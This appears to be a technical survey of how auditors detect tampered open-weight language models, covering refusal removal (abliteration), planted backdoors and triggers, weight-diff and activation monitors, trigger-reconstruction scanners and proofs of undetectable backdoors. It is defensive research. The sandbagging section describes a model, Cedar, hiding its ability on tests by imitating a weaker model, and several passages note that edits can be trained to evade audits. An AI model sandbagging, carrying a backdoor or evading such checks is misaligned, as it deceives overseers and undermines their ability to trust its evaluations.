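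## Can an auditor who holds the original weights tell what was changed?

An auditor who has the original weights can check in minutes whether a model's files differ from them. Telling whether the difference matters takes much more work, because people alter models for many ordinary reasons. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B alone (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*).

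### What checksums and signatures establish

A checksum, or hash, depends on every bit of a file, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. A mismatch is much less informative, because changing the last digit of one weight causes a mismatch just as removing all of the model's refusals does. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* notes that hashes also fail to match when a legitimate copy has been compressed or converted to another format.

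Hashing each file separately at least shows which files differ. Fafuła did this for the models in the stock-market study and found that uploaders of abliterated models can change more than the weights. The edited Gemma model came with a different chat template, the text that a program wraps around each message before the model reads it. Fafuła discarded that model's first run and repeated it with the original template, because the different template alone could have changed the answers.

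A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. A publisher can list the hash of every file in a manifest and sign the manifest with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for this in April 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF (2025), released a matching specification that June. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

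A signature shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but the same guide warns that it doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A supplier can sign a backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. Once a customer fine-tunes a signed model, the original signature no longer covers the result, so an auditor has to examine the change itself to judge the fine-tuned model.

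### Two measurements of a missing refusal

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined a measurement of activations with a measurement of weights. The activation measurement uses the original model's refusal direction, computed from 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In each of the middle layers, the audit measures how far apart the average harmful and harmless prompts lie along that direction. It averages these distances to get the model's gap, then compares the suspect with the original:

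$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap}(\text{suspect})}{\text{gap}(\text{original})}$$

In the toy residual stream used earlier, the average harmful request had a component of 6.4 along the refusal direction and the average harmless request had 1.4, a gap of 5. Dividing the changed model's gap by the original's puts models with large and small activations on the same scale. Ablation sets both components to 0, so the gap and the ratio are also 0. A harmless fine-tune might move the components to 6.1 and 1.6, which leaves a gap of 4.5 and a ratio of 0.9.

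The weight measurement asks how much of the change to a matrix lies in a single direction. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the change, from largest to smallest, the share is

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the squares are 9, 1 and 1, and the share is 9/11, or 0.82. Directional ablation changes each matrix by $-r r^{\top}W$, which has only one nonzero singular value, so its share is 1. If a fine-tune spread its change evenly over 100 directions, the share would be 0.01. Hurtado averages the share over the matrices that write to the residual stream in the middle layers. (Lee and colleagues' repair, described earlier, relied on a similar concentration in short harmful fine-tunes.)

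To add the two measurements, the audit first converts each to a standard score *z*, the number of standard deviations above the average for a reference group of models:

$$s = z(-\rho) + z(E_1)$$

Suppose the gap ratio in that group averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the weight share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect with a ratio of 0.2 and a share of 0.9 is two standard deviations below the average ratio and two above the average share, so it scores 2 + 2 = 4. The gap ratio's term has a minus sign because a small gap is suspicious.

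### How well the combination works

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public uncensored models, which had lost their refusals through ablation or fine-tuning, and on 37 harmless altered models from the same families. The harmless models were mostly fine-tunes but included nine merges, which blend the weights of several models. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.84 for the gap ratio and 0.90 for the weight share. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 53 of the 57 uncensored models and 5 of the 37 harmless ones.

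A host would also encounter model families that it had not used to set the threshold. When Hurtado left out each family in turn and set the threshold on the others, the audit flagged 90% of the uncensored models and 11% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the correct classification rates for the two groups) was 0.89. Because the test included only 37 harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. The test also excluded 14 models that still refused harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about partly successful edits.

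Each measurement makes up for a weakness in the other. The gap ratio tracks only one direction, so it can miss edits made by a tool such as Heretic, which removes refusal along several directions. The weight share usually still detects these edits. If an edit removed three directions with equal strength, the share would be 0.33, well above that of a change spread over a hundred directions. But the weight share responds to any concentrated change, so the gap ratio is useful for showing whether the change affected refusal.

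One of Hurtado's checks shows this weakness of the weight share. He removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The gap ratio stayed at 0.99, the weight share was 1.0, and the edited model gave no unsafe answers. For an auditor looking for lost refusals, the gap ratio was right, and a flag based on the weight share would have been a false alarm. The paper, however, presents the result as the weight share catching an edit that the gap ratio misses.

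Reasoning models are harder to audit because they may not decide whether to refuse until they have written some of their thinking, and the gap ratio uses activations at the last token of the prompt, before that thinking begins. The weight share still works on these models, and the four uncensored models that the combined audit missed were ordinary abliterated ones. However, Hurtado removed the written thinking before a safety classifier labelled the answers, so some labels for reasoning models may be wrong.

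Holding the original weights helps an auditor only if the comparison method is good. Hurtado also ran AMS, the activation scanner from *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, on the same models. With a fixed threshold and no reference, AMS flagged 35% of uncensored models in unseen families and 6% of harmless ones. Comparing each suspect with a trusted original changed those rates to 42% and 20%, which is no improvement overall. The gap ratio alone flagged 83% of the uncensored models and 27% of the harmless ones.

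### Where this audit fails

Both measurements depend on the reference being genuine. An honest mistake in choosing it has a limited effect. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the pretrained version instead of the original chat model, the weight share fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to flag. But if the supposed original has also lost its refusals, the measurements will show little difference between the two damaged models. An auditor therefore has to get the reference from its publisher, not from the person who uploaded the suspect model.

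Edits that strengthen safety can look similar to edits that remove it. Hurtado trained an abliterated model to give the long refusals described earlier as a defence against ablation. Its refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, but its weight share was still 1.0. The earlier ablation may account for some of that score, but the formula for the weight share doesn't depend on whether a change adds or removes refusals. None of the 37 harmless models had extra safety training, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher if the collection included such models.

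The 37 harmless models also included no compressed copies. Compressing a model by rounding its weights changes many of them at once, and the test doesn't show how often the audit would flag the 4-bit versions that many people download.

Some fine-tunes remove refusals without shrinking the gap between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* describes an uncensored Llama model that complied with 97% of harmful requests, although the gap was about as large as before and lay in much the same direction. Comparing the model's activations with the original's would miss the change. The weight share might still reveal it, since it stayed high in six ordinary Qwen fine-tunes that Hurtado examined, even as the models became uncensored.

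Hurtado showed on one small model that an owner can get an uncensored model past the audit by training specifically against it. The audit is useful for sorting models whose makers didn't try to hide anything, which probably include most abliterated models on public sites.

### Comparing a change with known changes

An auditor can distinguish added refusals from removed ones by comparing the change with examples of each. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a trusted model on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes from the harmful fine-tunes to get $\mu_H$, and those from the two harmless kinds to get $\mu_N$. They then fitted a suspect's change as a mixture of the two, with coefficients that can't be negative:

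$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_H\, \mu_H + \gamma_N\, \mu_N, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\gamma_H}{\gamma_H + \gamma_N}$$

If $\mu_H$ is (1, 0), $\mu_N$ is (0, 1) and the suspect's change is (3, 1), the score is 3/4.

In the most demanding test, the two models in each pair were trained on the same harmful prompts and differed only in the answers, which taught one to comply and the other to refuse. The score separated them with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.566 for a method based on the largest singular directions. Four to eight example fine-tunes of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen. Across 300 models, the score also rose with the success rate of jailbreaks, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93.

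The method was much worse at finding backdoors. Its AUROC was 0.232, and a value below 0.5 means it usually ranked backdoored models as less suspicious than clean ones. Adding examples of backdoored fine-tunes to the references raised the AUROC to 0.721. Reversing the original ranking would have given 0.768, but an auditor would have had no reason to reverse it in advance. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, so the results don't cover directional ablation or reinforcement learning.

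### Watching the changed directions while the model runs

A company that already runs a fine-tuned model can use the weight change to monitor its prompts. WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights*, decomposes the change to each matrix that writes to the residual stream and keeps the 20 strongest output directions. While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation *a* and each direction *u*:

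$$\cos(a, u) = \frac{a^{\top}u}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The method records the lowest and highest values seen so far along each direction and flags any prompt that falls outside that range. If ordinary prompts have stayed between −0.1 and 0.2 along one direction and a new prompt reaches 0.6, the new prompt may have activated something that the fine-tuning added.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more prompts. If all prompts come from the same source, the newest of *n* prompts has at most a 2/*n* chance of setting a new high or low along one direction. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so after a million prompts the rate is at most about 0.26%.

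Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoored model. On eight, it flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. On the ninth, a LoRA fine-tune, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were already common in the ordinary traffic. It did much better with different trigger words.

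The monitor also flagged questions about subjects that a model had unlearned, at rates that depended heavily on the unlearning method. It flagged 91% of these questions for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 95% for one with circuit breaking and 36% for one edited with RMU, with false alarms below 2%. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the directions to steer the RMU model's activations, the model regained 77% of its original score on hazardous biology, so the directions captured more of the edit than the low detection rate would indicate.

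These figures are rates for individual prompts, not for whole models. The monitor can warn an operator when someone uses a backdoor, but it can't establish before release that a model has none, because the trigger may not have appeared yet. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a more open-ended audit. They ran a million conversations through three public chat models and read the ones that produced the most extreme values. They found that Qwen used emoji unusually often, in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. They could find this only because the conversations included situations where a model might use emoji.

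### Reading the change without running the model

A backdoor is present in the weights even when no one types the trigger, so an auditor might find it from the weights alone. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the change to a model's early layers acts on each token in its vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. For example, a token that scores 5 stands out if clean fine-tunes average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a token that scores 9 is unremarkable if they average 8 with a standard deviation of 2.

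On two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, and an auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. The method doesn't show how to repair the model. Restoring every weight the method examined to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. Khilar found that an attacker who knows the test can defeat it.

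Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. A script turned the weight change into a one-page list of the tokens it affected most, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The models were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. In the backdoored ones, a trigger phrase made the code contact a different host, with an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On a typical page for a backdoored model, one row showed that the change promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".

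GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the change correctly in all 40, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description included the customer's request for this change of host, it flagged only 1 of the 47. The same edit can be an attack on one customer and a service to another, and an auditor can't tell which from the weights alone.

It is less clear that the language model added much to the page. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 clean models, compared with the language model's 7. Balanced accuracy was 92.8% for the language model and 88.8% for the script, a difference that could be due to chance. Bulut had also designed the page around this kind of backdoor. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models when the backdoor added an extra web request, and none of 12 when the backdoor changed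 one character of the address.

The approach failed on LoRA fine-tunes, where GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 backdoored models. Half of the page describes the last layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and that half was empty because these fine-tunes had changed only the attention matrices. But Bulut also ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that had become more likely. With that list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 LoRA models and 46 of the 47 others. The backdoor had slightly changed the models' predictions even on prompts where it didn't change what they wrote.

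This comparison of outputs is the better choice, on current evidence, for an auditor who can safely run the model. Bulut didn't test either approach against an attacker who knew about it.

### What a hosting platform could do

A platform such as Hugging Face could check the hash of every upload against signed releases and audit only the models that don't match. Hurtado recommends having a person review flagged models rather than rejecting them because of the flag. If 10 of 1,000 uploads have lost their refusals, reviewers would have about 118 models to examine instead of 1,000 at the rates measured on unseen families, though fewer than one in ten of those flags would be correct.

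The host could also ask each model some harmful questions. In the AMS study, running 20 such prompts took two or three minutes per model. Hurtado's own labels came from a test of this kind, so his results can't show that the audit finds missing refusals that a good behavioural test would overlook. The audit is more useful as a second check, because a model may refuse familiar test questions and comply with others. It matters most for models presented as ordinary, since a host can find the openly uncensored ones by their tags.

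A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can also inspect the training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave a language-model agent the data and access to the model before and after training. The agent caught about half of the harmful fine-tunes at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Signed records of a model's lineage would make the reference for these audits harder to fake. In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model signs the new version and records which model it came from. A host could follow the chain back to the original publisher and use that publisher's signed weights as the reference. An uploader could not pass off an already abliterated model as the original, because its files would not match the publisher's signature. But the uploader supplies the record of the model's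 parent, and could name the wrong model from a genuine publisher without invalidating any signature. The coalition's guide also suggests that hosts reject uploads with invalid signatures or with files that the manifest doesn't list.

The chain can also carry other claims, such as a test score or the data used for training. Meiklejohn and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose letting publishers prove properties of their datasets in this way. Without such a proof, a signed claim is only as reliable as its signer. If the claim turns out to be false, the signature identifies who made it, so others can stop trusting that signer.

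Compressed copies need their own signatures, because rounding changes the hash. Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would cover both full-precision and compressed weights, but it is an individual draft, not a standard. Adoption is also at an early stage. Besides NVIDIA's catalogue, OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data. As long as most hobbyists upload unsigned models, a host can't treat a missing signature as a sign of tampering.

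## What can be found without the original weights?

An auditor often has only the suspect model. The publisher may never have released the original, or the supplier may have trained the suspect from scratch, so no unaltered version exists. The auditor then faces three questions: whether someone altered the model, where in the weights the change is, and what it does. A method for answering one can be useless for the others.

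An auditor with the original can subtract it from the suspect to see which weights changed. Without it, nothing marks which features of the weights are abnormal, and there isn't even a single normal form to compare them with. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, list many ways to rewrite a transformer's weights without changing what it computes. For example, each attention head uses two of its matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$, only through a product, and for any invertible matrix $G$

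$$W_q W_k^{\top} = (W_q G)\,(W_k G^{-\top})^{\top}$$

If each matrix were a single number, 2 and 3 would give the same head as 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5, because each pair multiplies to 6. Two models can therefore behave identically even though their files contain quite different weights.

The difficulty also depends on the kind of damage. Missing refusals are fairly easy to find, because the auditor can ask harmful questions. A low score on virology may mean that the developer removed the knowledge, that the model is hiding it, or that the model never learned it. A backdoor may not show up in any ordinary test.

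### Reading the weights as text

In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a language model could audit another model just by reading its weights (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They trained language models of 190 million parameters each and poisoned two of the models so that a keyword would make them write gibberish. Poisoned examples appeared throughout one model's training, while the other was the clean model with some extra training on poisoned examples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the weights of the clean model and one of the poisoned models as plain text, and had to pick the poisoned one without running any code.

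Given two models, Astra correctly picked the poisoned one in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning happened throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it happened afterwards. Guessing would give at least seven correct answers 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence that Astra can detect poisoning done after training. The 10 runs with poisoning throughout training all used the same pair of models, so they don't show how often Astra would detect other poisoned models. The task was also easier than a real audit, because Astra knew that exactly one of the two models was poisoned.

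Astra never worked out the trigger or what the poison did. In the model poisoned throughout, it noticed that a few special tokens, which hardly ever occur in ordinary text, had trained input vectors, while in the clean model those vectors still looked freshly initialised. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but their vectors had probably been trained by the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. In the other poisoned model, it usually pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the extra training had made the model stop early.

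Astra had similar trouble with small networks that play games. From the weights of a Whac-A-Mole network, it correctly described the nine holes but mistook whacking for an action the player avoids. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra relied mostly on the input layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board. A language model's input vectors have a similar advantage because each belongs to a known token, but the layers between input and output have no such labels.

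The team also gave Astra a base model and two LoRA corrections, and asked which correction was malicious. Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases when the malicious correction made the model always lie or run a scam. When the malicious correction contained a backdoor, it chose correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, which is no better than chance. Lying affects nearly every answer, so it may leave a clearer mark on the weights than a behaviour that depends on a keyword.

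### Small changes spread over many weights

Goworek and colleagues think the later poisoning was harder to find because it made small changes across all the weights. Suppose the weights in a matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, and fine-tuning shifts each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The standard deviation of the new weights is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.0002^2} \approx 0.020001$$

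which is only 0.005% larger than before. Clean matrices probably differ from one another by much more than that, so this tells the auditor nothing. Astra had both files in the poisoning test, but it couldn't run code to subtract one from the other and isolate the shifts.

Real fine-tuning isn't random, so it may leave patterns that a detector can learn. Wolanowsky and colleagues tested this on 4,000 language models with 3 to 5 million parameters. They trained all the models on Shakespeare, then used LoRA to fine-tune half of them on Wikipedia, changing a random selection of matrices in each. Their detector represents a model as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, so it treats many equivalent ways of writing the same model identically.

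The graph detector distinguished fine-tuned models from the rest with an AUROC of 0.956 and an accuracy of 86%. Detectors that treated the weights as a plain list were right only 50% of the time. Another version of the graph detector labelled individual weights as changed or unchanged with 95.2% accuracy, compared with about 76% for labelling every weight unchanged.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can leave traces detectable without the original weights. But the detector learned what was normal from thousands of tiny models trained on the same text, and nobody has thousands of clean versions of a large chat model. The detector also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one, because all the fine-tuning was on Wikipedia.

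### Testing what the model does

Running the model is the most direct way to learn what a change does, but it shows only how the model behaves on the inputs the auditor tries. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. An auditor who tested a thousand per second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

A sandbagging model underperforms on the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game, described by Taylor and colleagues, to find out whether auditors could catch this. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked on some tests, and the auditors had to identify those two. They didn't have the original models, only a weaker model that they knew to be honest.

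The auditors, who weren't allowed to train the models, were right about one of the five after 160 person-hours. They accused all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging on many tests. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model's probabilities, so its mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. Two of the harmless models had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which the other team had added to attract suspicion. The third was a copy of the auditors' own honest model, padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors suspected it because they expected a model of that size to do better.

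Trying different prompts misled the auditors because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. Linear probes for deception gave Cedar unusually high scores, but double negatives also raised the scores, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, when they could train the models, and finished with two correct verdicts. Training on a single demonstration exposed Cedar and helped to clear one harmless model. But the auditors withdrew their correct accusation against the other sandbagging model because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking exercises where it underperformed. The rules also required at least 90% confidence to get credit for catching a sandbagger, which probably encouraged the auditors to overstate their suspicions. One team and five models are too few to establish how often such audits fail,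 but the game shows that skilled auditors can be confidently wrong.

The usual measure of whether random noise in the weights reveals a hidden skill is the improvement ratio

$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma} A(\sigma)}{A(0)}$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the model's accuracy with noise of strength $\sigma$. If a model scores 60% without noise and 57%, 63% and 40% at three noise levels, the ratio is 63/60, or 1.05. Picking the best of several scores favours a ratio above 1 even when the model is hiding nothing, because scores vary by chance. This may be part of the reason why, as described earlier, the ratios in the auditing game were so similar with and without sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models that they had merely told to underperform, so noise may work mainly on the shallowest kind of sandbagging.

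### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor can sometimes get a backdoored model to reveal its trigger instead of having to guess it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise the training examples used to insert the backdoor. When the Microsoft researchers gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it frequently wrote out one of these examples, including the trigger.

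Their scanner collects 510 outputs this way, finds strings that keep recurring, and places pieces of them before ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate *x* a score that is low when the model reacts as if to a trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

Here *P* is a set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the words of the prompt to the candidate. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

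$L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The entropy is 2 bits if four next tokens are equally likely, but about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase after a trigger, with no false alarms on the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20% is still plausible. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. It doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and in one insecure-code model the scanner found a working trigger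 that didn't resemble the real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off harmful answers.

These models covered only two kinds of backdoor, with one fixed trigger for each. The auditor can run the scanner's search without knowing the hidden behaviour, but the final check depends on the kind of behaviour. For the fixed phrase, it measured how similar the answers were, and for the insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that slightly biased financial advice would need a different check. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test the scanner against an attacker who had prepared for it.

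The search works less well when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. This tested only free sampling at a single setting, so the full scanner might do better.

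The search may also fail if the model didn't learn its backdoor from examples. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a similar search on two altered versions of a small Llama model. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, and 31 of its 39 outputs contained the hidden phrase, though none contained the trigger. The other got its backdoor from a weight edit, and its outputs contained neither the phrase nor the trigger.

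An operator can sometimes notice a backdoor as it activates without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites linear probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in test models with an AUROC above 0.99. Like the monitor described in the last section, these probes can't show before release that a model has no backdoor. Knowing which features respond to a trigger isn't enough to disable the backdoor, because those features don't necessarily control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* reports this result from 2026 experiments on models that switch from English to French or German after a known trigger.

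### A scan that never declares a model clean

Tanveer also built a scanner that works with or without the original weights and looks for evidence an investigator can read. It inserts rare and special tokens into ordinary conversations, records unusual activations, and searches the model's answers for requests to run programs or to download or read files. It doesn't carry out these requests. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds such a request in a realistic context, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds neither.

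On 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five altered ones backdoored. It labelled the fifth altered model and all 17 clean ones suspicious, and no model clean. The evidence behind the "backdoored" labels is the useful result, because an investigator can learn from it what the hidden behaviour is, which Astra never managed by reading weights. In an altered Phi-4-mini, the scanner found a token that made the model output a request to open Notepad, and in an altered Llama-3.1-8B it found six that made the model output a request to open the calculator.

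The "suspicious" verdict is uninformative because every clean model received it. Rare tokens can produce unusual activations even in a model nobody has tampered with. A "clean" verdict, had the scanner given any, would have covered only the tokens and contexts it tried. Tanveer also refined the rules on models from the same collection, after earlier versions had raised false alarms over text such as a harmless tutorial on encoding, so the rate of four in five could be lower on new models.

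### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their proofs concern classifiers, such as a program that approves or rejects loans. If the program is backdoored, someone with a secret key can slightly alter any application so that the program approves it, while the program otherwise behaves normally.

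One proof shows that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier from auditors who can only send inputs and see the outputs. The backdoor activates when the input contains a hidden digital signature. Without the signing key, finding even one input that activates it is as hard as forging a signature. The proof doesn't settle whether the backdoor could be found in an open-weight model, because an auditor who has the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

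The other proofs cover auditors who can see everything, including the weights and training data, but apply only to two simple kinds of model: one based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces its random numbers with others that only look random. For any efficient detector *D* that answers 1 for "backdoored",

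$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean}) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. Since the true-positive rate can't exceed the false-positive rate by more than $\varepsilon$ at any threshold, the detector's AUROC is at most $0.5 + \varepsilon$.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this to deeper networks under three conditions. The first layer must be random and untrained and must reduce *n* inputs to a smaller number *m*, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The bound $\varepsilon$ is then about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring slowly growing factors, and holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The backdoor's owner can alter any input so that the network treats the new version as almost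 identical to the old one.

None of these proofs covers an ordinary transformer trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an extension to some language models, but it relies on a form of code obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use, and even the honest models in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a related general result that efficient defence against backdoors with randomly chosen triggers is impossible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

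The proofs also don't apply to damage that shows up on ordinary inputs. An undetectable backdoor must leave normal behaviour essentially unchanged, but a model that has lost its refusals behaves differently whenever someone asks a harmful question. Many real backdoors are probably detectable too. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable traces, and Microsoft's scanner found such traces in most of its test models. Audits can therefore catch many altered models, but a clean result can't rule out every backdoor.

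Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of searching the finished model. A supplier could prove that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers the buyer provided or could verify. This would block attacks that tamper only with the randomness, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training itself. The buyer also needs to know what the right procedure is, which is hard when it is paying the supplier for that expertise.
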